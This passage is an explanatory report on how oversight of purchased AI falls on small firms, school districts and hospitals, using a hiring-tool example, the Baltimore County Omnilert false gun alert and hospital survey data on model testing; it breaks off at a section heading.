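# Who carries the oversight burden when under-resourced organizations deploy AI

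## What overseeing an AI system involves, and who can be made to do it

Small firms, schools, small hospitals and local governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they could not have built and often cannot test. The organization that uses such a system in its own work is the deployer, and the company that makes or sells it is the vendor (the "provider" in EU law and the "developer" in Colorado's). Somebody has to oversee the system, which means choosing it, testing it, monitoring it, correcting it and, if necessary, stopping it. The oversight burden is the duty to do this work, its cost, and the loss that follows when nobody does it. Many deployers lack the staff, skill, data or access that the work requires, a shortfall called the capacity gap. Small and medium enterprises employ 60% of the world's workers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which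 lists limited technical expertise among their difficulties in deploying AI.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Because oversight is deliberate, someone has to assign people to the role, train them and give them the means to do it. The framework divides the work into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, a person must have the right information, notice the warning sign in it and interpret that sign correctly. To intervene, the same person needs authority, skill, an understanding of the situation, the willingness to act and an available action without unacceptable drawbacks. An overseer who lacks these things can be blamed for a failure they had no way to prevent.

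### One hiring tool, six tasks

A firm of 20 people that hires three or four a year might subscribe to software that scores recorded job interviews and ranks the applicants. Gaube and colleagues work through nearly the same product in an appendix. Their version transcribes each applicant's answers, passes the text to a module trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, and produces a fit score from 0 to 100. Its weak point is poor audio, which causes transcription errors. These errors get worse when the applicant's first language is not English, and they can lower the score enough that a good candidate loses the job because of a cheap microphone.

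The employer in that appendix has three kinds of overseer. A hiring manager decides whether the score is usable for each applicant, a technician monitors error rates and fairness measures across all applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to discrimination. One person can fill several of these roles. At the 20-person firm, the owner or the office manager fills every role that the vendor does not.

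Oversight starts before the purchase, when the firm chooses a product. The firm has to question the vendor's accuracy claims, which takes technical skill, time and documents about how the vendor built and tested the product. The vendor has all of these, but it also has a reason to show its product in a good light. The firm better understands the job it needs the product to do, and only the firm can decide not to buy.

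Local testing, which means measuring how well the system works on the deployer's own cases, is difficult. The firm could run old interviews through the software and compare the scores with how those people later performed. But it knows only how the people it hired performed, so it cannot tell whether the software would be wrong to reject someone the firm also rejected. It also hires only a handful of people a year, too few for the comparison to show much. The vendor may have data on thousands of applicants to its other customers, and staff who can analyse it, but none of those people applied to this firm.

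Human review is a person's check of a single output before anyone acts on it. The deployer is better placed than the vendor to do this, because the office manager knows the job, can watch the recording and has the authority to ignore the score. But Gaube and colleagues say a bad score may still slip through because there are many applicants and little time. In their hypothetical system, a tool warns the hiring manager when audio quality drops or transcription errors rise. Without that warning, the manager would have to watch every recording, which is the work the firm bought the software to avoid. Only the vendor can readily build the warning in.

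After the first weeks, monitoring means measuring performance repeatedly to see whether it has changed. This requires logs, a benchmark and someone who understands both. The vendor holds the logs and knows when it last altered the model, while the firm sees little beyond its own rankings. But after six months the firm learns whether the top-ranked applicant turned out to be any good, which the vendor learns only if its customers report back.

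A rejected applicant who complains will write to the firm, because it is probably the only party she has heard of. The firm can reopen her application, but to explain the low score it may need the transcript, the error rate and an account of how the evaluation module works. The vendor holds that account. In the appendix, the hiring manager passes such problems to a technician within the same oversight structure. For a small firm, the technician is likely to be someone at the vendor's help desk whom nobody at the firm knows.

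Stopping its own use of the software is the only task the firm can do alone. It can ignore a single score or drop the software at any time, though it would then have to read applications by hand and perhaps pay out the subscription. It cannot repair the transcription module, and its decision to stop does not help applicants at the vendor's other customers.

### What the work costs a small deployer

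Some of these costs are fixed however few people the deployer serves, while others are variable and rise with each case. Learning to read a vendor's test report takes an employer about as long for 50 applicants a year as for 50,000, but reviewing scores one at a time takes a thousand times longer for 50,000. If the fixed costs were $10,000 a year, for illustration, they would come to $200 per applicant for the small employer and 20 cents for the large one.

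*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which considers how companies that sell in several markets might respond to EU rules, suggests that monitoring after sale "may be mostly a fixed cost". A vendor can spread that cost over all its customers, while a deployer can spread it only over its own cases.

Smaller firms do not necessarily have fewer legal duties. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff that has the same statutory obligations as a global bank. It must get consent before marketing to anyone, use personal data only for the purpose for which it was collected, and be able to show the regulator that it has done both. For compliance it relies on an outside consultant who comes in two days a month, and nobody is in charge of security.

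Organizations that lack staff who can oversee AI could hire them, but this is expensive. Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025), in *Why Small Businesses Must Not Get Left Behind In The AI Boom*, point out that a firm would have to pay for knowledgeable staff while it is also paying for new technology. They want large AI companies to fund training and support for small buyers.

Meanwhile, staff start using AI before their employers are ready. For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2026), Ali, Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 15 technology leaders and specialists between March and May 2025, most of them at environmental groups and the rest at humanitarian and development bodies. Staff regularly used tools such as ChatGPT in their own work, but their organizations could not assess vendors' claims, guarantee that the tools complied with data rules, or bring this use under common governance.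 Seven of the 15 described a gap of this kind. The organizations could not match private-sector pay for engineers, so people without specialist knowledge ended up evaluating the products. Nine interviewees said their organizations depended heavily on outside AI companies, and some said that high prices pushed them toward cheap consumer tools with weak governance.

Some interviewees responded by refusing to rely on AI. One head of digital transformation avoided using it for recruitment because of worries about bias and privacy, and another interviewee rejected AI-supported decisions when the model's outputs came without an explanation. Refusing is also a form of oversight, and it takes few resources, but the organization loses whatever the tool would have done for it.

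Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the researchers recruited participants through a network of organizations they already worked with. The sample also leans toward large international NGOs in richer countries. If anything, that makes the result more worrying for small deployers, since an international NGO with a global head of data and AI is better equipped than a 20-person firm.

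### Duty, work and loss

The question of who carries the burden combines three questions: who has the legal duty to oversee the system, who is able to do the work, and who bears the loss when nobody does it. For the hiring tool, each can have a different answer. In Gaube and colleagues' example, the employer's hiring manager has the duty to keep hiring free of discrimination. The technical part of the work needs skills and records that a small employer would have to get from the vendor. The applicant who never gets an interview bears the loss first, and may never learn that a transcription error was the reason.

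*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same mismatch, that the people subject to AI bear the harm while the organizations that provide or deploy it can prevent it. A company has a reason to prevent harm to outsiders if that harm eventually leads to fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. As an indirect test of whether it does, the paper compares 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must cover risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Half the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, but of only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Disclosure is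 an imperfect sign of what a company takes seriously, and a 20-person firm makes no such filings. Still, the pattern suggests that much harm never becomes a cost to the party that could have prevented it.

A court can reassign the loss after harm occurs, though perhaps not to the party that should have done the overseeing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% put some of the fault on the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that software is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again among the victim, the person who had used the AI and the company that ran it. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the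 cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting. Of the parties in these cases, the user most resembles a small firm working with a tool it bought.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The best-known principle for deciding who should bear a loss comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's work on accidents. It holds that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which gives that party a reason to take care. Calabresi called that party the cheapest cost avoider.

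Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of a Yale Law Journal article, contrast the idea with the usual test for negligence. Under that test, a defendant is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability, so the court has to compare the two itself. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's simpler test, the court decides which party is best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result, and that party bears the loss.

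They use an example to show why the choice matters. Suppose one party could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. If the law doesn't hold the first party liable when the victim was also careless, the first party can do nothing and rely on the victim to spend the $50, which is $45 more than necessary. A vendor may likewise leave out a cheap audio warning if it expects the law to blame the employer for not listening to every recording.

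In some cases it is clear who should bear the burden of preventing harm. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, report a 2003 judgment from Venice about a girl who was seriously injured when she fell against the glass wall of a school gym. The court held the public authority liable, reasoning that the cost should fall on whoever was best placed to control the risk and pay for precautions. The authority controlled both the glass and the activities beside it, while the pupil could have avoided the risk only by skipping the class.

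With purchased AI, those two kinds of control are divided between the vendor, who knows the system, and the deployer, who knows the setting. The vendor can fix a transcription fault once for every customer, while each customer would have to find it separately. But if a firm uses a tool built for ranking sales staff to choose a bookkeeper, the firm could easily have avoided the mistake, and the vendor would hardly know it had happened. Even simple choices by the deployer can matter. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* tested an AI agent on a mock-up of a small wealth-management firm. When the agent's configuration stated the purpose of its task, the agent refused six successive requests for a longer list of marketing recipients. So the principle picks out a cheapest avoider for each kind of failure, and for a single product that may be the vendor for some failures and the deployer for others. Calabresi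 and Hirschoff concede in a footnote that the party best placed to judge a risk is not always the one best placed to act on it, and that a court must then compare the parties' advantages.

Several economic studies favor placing the burden on the vendor. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that they tend to find that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that operators can do less to prevent it as systems become more autonomous and as developers know more than operators do. The paper is about catastrophes rather than products like hiring tools, but a vendor also knows far more about its system than a 20-person customer does. Another argument for placing the burden on vendors is that they can absorb losses more easily. Calabresi counted the cost of spreading losses separately from the cost of the accidents themselves, and a manufacturer can spread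 losses by charging every customer slightly more. The small firm would then pay for oversight through its subscription.

If the vendor bears all the responsibility, the deployer has little reason to monitor the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that exempts one of them encourages that party to invest too little in prevention. For the same reason, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that developer and deployer should be jointly liable when a system keeps changing in response to data from its users.

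Sharing responsibility can also fail. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa 2007) distinguishes accidents in which one party's care replaces the other's from accidents in which each party's care makes the other's more useful. The cheapest-cost-avoider principle applies to the first kind, where care by both is wasteful. Overseeing a hiring tool is partly of the second kind, since the vendor's audio warning makes the manager's review more effective. The paper shows that even in the first kind, both parties take too little care when they cannot tell which of them is the cheapest avoider. Care by either one lowers the expected liability of both, so each relies on the other.

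Their model assumes strangers who cannot bargain beforehand, like two drivers on a road, whereas a vendor and a deployer sign a contract. Nguyen and colleagues treat the division of liability between the company behind a model and the company that deploys it as largely a matter for such contracts, because both are likely to be corporations able to negotiate. That fairly describes two large companies, but a 20-person firm that clicks through a vendor's standard terms is in no position to negotiate, and the applicant has signed no contract.

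Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer regulation, in which a regulator tells each party in advance what it must do and fines any party that fails to do it, whether or not an accident follows. They assume an ideal regulator, and the remedy also works only if the party given a task can do it. If a legislature orders the small firm to track error rates while the vendor keeps the logs, the firm cannot track them and can only pay the fine or give up the software.

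## A school district and its AI gun detector

Unlike a 20-person firm, Baltimore County Public Schools, a Maryland district with 165 schools, has a safety department whose staff check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. On the evening of October 20, 2025, these staff dismissed a false alert about a gun at Kenwood High School. Police officers still handcuffed a student at gunpoint because the school's principal had missed the message canceling the alert.

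### How an alert reaches the police

The district introduced Gun Detect, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, in 2023. The software searches images from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) called the purchase the largest deployment of its kind in the country. The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, puts the contract at $2.6 million over three years, ending in 2027. That comes to roughly $5,250 per school per year.

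Two groups of people review the software's detections before anyone calls the police. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring staff review any detection that passes a set threshold and forward the ones that worry them. The district's safety department then reviews those. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the department either validates an alert and calls the police, or cancels it and nobody takes further action. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes."

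The update does not mention the vendor's reviewers, although the district pays for them. Matthews reports that the district allocates $560,000 a year to Omnilert's monitoring service, or about $5.09 per student.

### The evening of October 20

Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside the school with friends after football practice, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home. The software flagged something in his hand and put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to a lawsuit that he and three other students later filed. Omnilert's monitoring team then reviewed the image. In an early news story that the police union FOP Lodge 4 reposted, a company spokesperson said that the image "closely resembled a gun being held" and that the team had verified it.

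Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 p.m. Five people from the school system and ten from the county police received it. Between 7:05 and 7:06, three people reviewed the images and canceled the alert: the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a police department facilitator who works with schools.

The principal, Kate Smith, had received the alert as a text message. She opened the link, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer stationed at the school. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law brought a case for the four students. In *Omnilert*, its account of the case, it alleges that Smith sent the officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. Because it was after school hours, the officer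 called the local precinct.

The first police car arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Officers approached with their guns drawn, ordered Allen to his knees, then handcuffed and searched him. The lawsuit says they did the same to his three friends. They found no gun. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" Allen told a television station, as quoted in Dirks's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution*.

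The police department's facilitator had helped cancel the alert and had known for eleven minutes that there was no gun when the precinct took the school officer's call. But the cancellation only closed the alert inside Omnilert's software. A school officer's call to a precinct does not go through that software, so nothing stopped it.

### What the Inspector General found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained that the district's AI was ineffective and targeted disadvantaged students and students of color. In November 2025, the office reported that someone who zooms in on the image on a phone can overlook the text message announcing a cancellation, according to The Baltimore Banner. Smith, the principal, told investigators that she had tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had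 cleared the school grounds.

The district told investigators that principals and other administrators had received training in person before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs, so the office could not verify this. The office found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had trained nobody individually, though an online course was available to staff. The district had a dedicated safety department but could not show who had learned its procedure, even though keeping a list of names requires no technical skill or help from the vendor.

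The office made three recommendations:

- The district should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- The district should hold biannual training for its executive staff and the police.

The district said it would adopt them. It also said that the report "affirms the information" from its own review, and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that month. A week after the incident, it had already promised annual reminders and told administrators to take concerns directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools.

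Retraining is the easiest of these changes, but it relies on a principal remembering the right procedure when she believes a student has a gun. The Lawyers' Committee proposes two changes that rely less on memory. Cancellations would appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone. Either change would have given the precinct a chance to stop the response after 7:17. Omnilert could also stamp "canceled" across the image so that everyone who opened the link would see it, in every district that uses the software.

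The office concluded that the software "did not show any bias" because it analyzes objects and does not use a person's race or gender. The office also found that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, rather than the bag alone. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded. He doubted that the technology was suitable for people with dark skin, and he asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

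The office's reasoning doesn't fully answer either point. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for instance if it has trouble telling an object from a dark hand in poor light. To find out, someone would have to compare false alerts across groups of students. Inspecting the software couldn't settle Davis's second question, because it is about people. The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, argues that adults overreact to the behavior of Black students, who make up 39% of the county's enrollment but 62% of its suspensions. Those figures are a reason to ask the question, but they don't establish what the principal was thinking.

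### Whether the system worked

The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the system "did what it was supposed to do" (Parker and Pryce, *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*). After the students sued in November 2026, Omnilert apologized to them but also defended its design. The company said that the system sends trained people "anything that could be a firearm" because missing a real gun is the worst outcome (WCBM, *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company*, 2026).

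The claim is right in this narrow sense. A detector that must not miss guns will flag harmless objects, and its designers expect people to dismiss those alerts, as the district's staff did in two minutes. This design moves work from the vendor to the deployer. If Omnilert lowers its threshold to catch more guns, its customers have more alerts to review and more chances to mishandle one. The company would take much of the blame for a gun it missed, while the consequences of a false alert fall mainly on the district and its students, unless a court rules otherwise.

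County politicians disagreed about what had failed. Izzy Patoka, a county councilman, called the incident "a complete failure of the AI system." But people failed too, since the response to the software's mistake would have ended at 7:06 if everyone had followed the procedure. His colleague Julian Jones, a former fire chief, said that very bad events tend to have "multiple failure points," and asked the district to review its procedures. Five days later, Jones commended the district and the police for their response and joined them in calling for annual retraining. He said they had shown him examples of the system helping to prevent bad outcomes, but their joint statement describes none, so the public cannot weigh them against the Kenwood incident.

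The public also cannot judge the image, because Omnilert declined to release it, citing its privacy policy. The company said that lighting and other problems had made the bag look like a gun. Allen says that police showed him the image and that "it looked like a bag of chips."

Schools in neighboring Baltimore City use scanners from another company, Evolv. Councilman Mark Conway called for hearings there on how governments buy such systems. The city's school board had approved the Evolv contract without public input, in a single vote on nine items, which left little room to question the vendor's claims.

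### Why false alerts are normal, and what reviewing them costs

Almost every alert from a gun detector will be false, even if the detector is good, because guns in schools are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a district has 100 schools and that each gets one false alert a month over a ten-month school year. That makes 1,000 false alerts. Suppose also that once a year somebody carries a gun where a camera could detect it, and that the software catches such guns 90% of the time. The district can then expect 0.9 real alerts a year, and the share of alerts that are real is

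0.9 / (1,000 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0009,

or about one in 1,100. Perfect detection would raise this only to one in 1,001. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time, and would miss the only gun of the year.

The assumed rate of false alerts is plausible. It would produce 3,300 alerts over two school years at Baltimore County's 165 schools, and the district's staff have received thousands since 2023. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged before forwarding the rest. The Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. This means that fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required a call.

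The students' lawsuit treats the remaining 99% of forwarded alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that this goes too far, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The distinction makes little difference to the reviewers' workload, since someone has to look at every alert to classify it.

At two minutes each, about what the Kenwood review took, 1,000 alerts take 33 hours a year to review, less than one person's working week. Most of the expense is in having someone available whenever an alert arrives. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and sick leave. A district needs those five people whether it has one school or a hundred. If each costs $80,000 a year, again for illustration, the post costs $4,000 per school in the large district and $400,000 in a district with a single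 school, where the alerts would take only 20 minutes a year to review.

A small district could save money by staffing the post only during the school day, but then nobody would be on duty for an alert like Kenwood's, which came at 7:04 in the evening, when students were still on the grounds. More likely, a small district would add the job to a principal's existing duties. At Kenwood, a principal looking alone at the picture on her phone reached the wrong conclusion about an alert that three people in the safety department and the police had correctly dismissed.

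The alternative is to pay the vendor to watch, which spreads the cost of the post across its customers. Omnilert says it serves more than 600 schools in 50 districts. Baltimore County's $560,000 would pay five people $112,000 each, so a district that large might be able to run its own post for the same money. But its staff would have to review about 25 times as many detections, including all those Omnilert now filters out. A district with five schools can probably afford to have someone watching at all hours only by sharing the vendor's post.

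The vendor's reviewers can't replace the district's. At Kenwood, they forwarded an image that the district's staff rejected almost at once. A vendor that regards a missed gun as the worst possible outcome has good reason to forward every doubtful case, so someone at the district still has to be ready to reject false alarms.

### The principal as a "moral crumple zone"

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest an automated system who is blamed when it fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming this person similarly protects the technology's reputation.

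Much of what followed the Kenwood incident fits this description. The district and the vendor said the technology had worked. The police said their officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had, and that the principal had made contact after the safety team canceled the alert. That left Smith as the one who had made the mistake. The Public Justice Center called on the district to hold her "fully accountable, including termination if warranted." Yet she had not chosen the software, set its threshold or designed a message that was easy to miss. The district had also sent her an alarming picture "for awareness" but could not show that it had trained her to handle one.

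But the concept fits Smith less well than it would fit, say, an operator whose machine suddenly hands over control in an emergency. She made the decision that brought the police, about a quarter of an hour after the alert, though she had no control over the detection itself. The district expected administrators to work directly with its security staff. When she tried and failed to reach them, she could have looked for a newer message before going to the officer. The Public Justice Center blames her partly for a bias it sees in how adults treat Black students, a criticism that would apply even if a passerby had reported the gun. It also asked for an independent investigation of the whole chain of decisions, not just hers.

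The blame has since spread further. The Inspector General's recommendations addressed the district's procedures. The lawsuit, filed on November 17, 2026, names Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. It accuses the company of negligence, the schools of lacking adequate procedures, and the police of an unlawful stop and search. The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using the software, or anything comparable, until they have proper procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has ruled on these claims. The district declined to comment on the case, though TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the district is standing by the system.

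Even if Smith was a crumple zone for blame, the students were harmed first and most. Davis said a month after the incident that his grandson was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had detained him. A lawyer for the four students said in 2026 that they all had flashbacks and nightmares. They had no part in overseeing the system and could have avoided the harm only by not having a snack in view of a school camera.

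### What a district can find out for itself

A district can use its own records to count false alerts, time the reviews, and check how often a canceled alert still led to a police call. This doesn't require access to the software's inner workings, but someone has to keep the records and read them. In Baltimore County, the public learned the main figures from a state investigation that began with complaints. The county had another false alarm besides the one at Kenwood. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267* records that police searched Parkville High after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon.

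Missed guns are much harder to measure. In the illustrative district with 100 schools, one detectable gun appears each year. If the software catches it, the district learns very little about how many guns the software would miss, because software that catches only half of all guns would still catch that one half the time. A district with five schools and the same rate of guns per school would wait 20 years, on average, for a single case.

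Missing a real gun can be far more harmful than raising a false alert. In January 2025, a 17-year-old killed a fellow student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. The software did not detect the handgun. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The suit alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and how visible the weapon is. No court has yet tested those claims. If they are right, a vendor's general accuracy figure is of little use to a school, because detection depends on that school's own cameras and corridors.

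A district could test this by having staff carry replica guns past its cameras at different distances and times of day, with the police warned in advance. If the software detected the gun in 90 of 100 passes, the true detection rate under those conditions would probably be between about 84% and 96%. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that districts test whether such a system works as advertised before they buy it, and publish its errors afterward. The trial would take planning, some knowledge of statistics and the vendor's cooperation. A large district might manage that, but a superintendent with five schools and no safety department would find it difficult.

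A state could do such work once for all its districts. Maryland passed a law in 2025 ordering a two-year study of ways to detect weapons in middle and high schools. According to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), the first year went to documenting which systems the schools already had. By then, Omnilert had been running in every Baltimore County school for more than a year. The published reports will also omit details about individual schools and districts, which state law protects, so a small district considering the same software will not be able to look up how it performed in Baltimore County.

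## Small hospitals and the testing of purchased models

A small hospital may see too few cases in a year to test the AI it buys, though it should find testing easier than a school district does because the events it wants to predict happen every year. Many US hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that occurs in roughly 3% of hospital stays. A hospital with 600 admissions a year sees only about 18 such cases, so it would have to collect them for years to learn what share of them the software catches. It may also have nobody who could do the analysis.

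### Two publications, two ways of counting

National figures on how many hospitals test their models come from the American Hospital Association's yearly IT survey. The association writes to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's IT fill it in. In 2023 the association first asked about predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of falling or chance of missing an appointment.

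In a study for the journal *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analyzed that year's answers from 2,425 hospitals. They found that 65% used predictive models (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Of the hospitals that used them, 61% tested models for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% tested for bias, meaning that a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others.

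*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), adds hospitals' answers for 2024. That year, 71% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 82% tested the models for accuracy and 74% tested them for bias.

Most of the apparent one-year rise of 30 percentage points in bias testing between the two publications comes from a difference in which hospitals they count. The brief's 2024 figures, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, include hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models. Nong's figures evidently count only hospitals that tested all or most of them, because the brief's own 2023 figures for that group are nearly the same, at 63% and 44%. By that measure, the 2024 figures are 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic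 Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same numbers from the same surveys. So hospitals that already tested some models tested more of them, while the share that tested any model for accuracy rose only from 80% to 82%.

In 2023, 58% of hospitals answered the survey, and in 2024, 51% did. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that didn't answer were more often small, rural and outside any hospital system. Researchers give more weight to the small hospitals that did answer, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. A small hospital with someone free to answer questions about AI is probably also more likely to have someone free to test it.

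### Independent hospitals

ASTP, the federal health technology office that published the brief, breaks down the 2024 answers by type of hospital. The last three columns below show percentages of the hospitals that use predictive models. These percentages appear to include only hospitals that ran the check on all or most of their models. Critical access hospitals are very small and at least 35 miles from the next hospital.

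| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Tests accuracy | Tests for bias | Monitors after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
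| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Being independent matters much more than being small. On accuracy testing, the largest hospitals are 9 points ahead of the smallest, while hospitals in systems are 35 points ahead of independent ones. This is consistent with testing costs being mostly fixed, since a 50-bed hospital in a system can use the system's analysts. But the categories overlap, and the table doesn't show how small independent hospitals compare with large independent ones.

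The gap also grew from 2023 to 2024. The share of hospitals testing models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those in hospital systems, while among independent hospitals it went from 44% to 41%.

Most independent hospitals avoid the problem by not using models. If 37% use models and 59% of those hospitals don't test most of theirs, about 22% of all independent hospitals rely on largely untested models. The same calculation for hospitals in systems gives 21%. In an interview for Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), Nong described hospitals with few resources as having "two bad choices". They can use tools they cannot validate, or avoid AI and perhaps lose something that would have helped their patients. Patients bear the loss in both cases and are unlikely to know which choice their hospital made.

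Nong's team also found that hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models tested more often. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), the team suggested that other hospitals may skip testing because of its cost, because they lack technical skill or financial incentive, or because they believe that the harms are small or that testing isn't required. That last belief may change, as the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026 (HIT Consultant, 2026).

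Building a model takes much the same expertise as testing one, and few independent hospitals have it. Among hospitals that used models in 2024, 55% of those in hospital systems had models they had developed themselves, compared with 23% of independent hospitals. Among critical access hospitals that used models, 90% got some from the vendor of their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. Of the leading vendor's customers, 80% tested for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals. That vendor may make testing easier, or it may have richer customers.

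Resources don't guarantee good oversight either. Before the national study, Nong interviewed staff at 13 academic medical centers. Some had a committee that reviewed every AI tool, but at others a single person decided which tools to use. Only four of the 13 said they considered equity.

### What counts as an evaluation

The survey asked what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system." A 20-bed hospital in a chain could therefore truthfully report a test that included only patients at the chain's city hospital 100 miles away. Tests like that may account for some of the systems' lead, but they provide little information about patients at the smaller member hospitals.

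The question also did not set a minimum number of patients, a time limit or a standard to meet. A hospital that once compared ten risk scores with ten charts could give the same answer as one that ran a year-long study. The result of even a careful test depends on what the hospital counts as a case. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* examined one locally trained model and found that its measured performance varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

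In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy testing, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring, though the respondents were among the people best placed to know. If the brief's totals include these replies, as its notes suggest, only about 3% of hospitals said outright that they had tested no model for accuracy. Hospitals may also have exaggerated what they do. Nong's team listed this among the study's limitations, according to the trade news outlet MedTech Dive, because excitement about AI and worry about bias both give hospitals a reason to exaggerate.

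Three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models. This may mean that several people check each model, or that each leaves the checking to the others.

### Newer figures on use, but not on testing

Hospitals have since adopted far more AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used the 2025 survey and found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI. Predictive models were used by 69% of hospitals, and generative AI, which produces text, by 77%. Use of generative AI tools built into the health record nearly doubled, from 32% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper contains no results on testing. The American Hospital Association (2026) asked about AI again in this year's survey.

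The most recent evidence on testing dates from 2024, and it suggests that the hospitals that tested most thoroughly were not the first to adopt generative AI. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) each hospital applied to most of its predictive models. About 47% of the users applied all three and 33% applied none. Among hospitals that already had generative AI or planned to get it within a year, those that applied all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to have it already than those that applied one. Hospitals that applied none were also slower to adopt it than those that applied one, so less testing did not consistently go with earlier adoption.

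Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive models in 2025, but the difference for generative AI was small and not statistically significant. Hospitals most often use generative AI to listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. A doctor can check a draft against what the patient said a few minutes earlier. A risk score is harder to check because it predicts an illness the patient does not yet have, and testing its accuracy takes many patients.

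### Why a small hospital cannot measure accuracy alone

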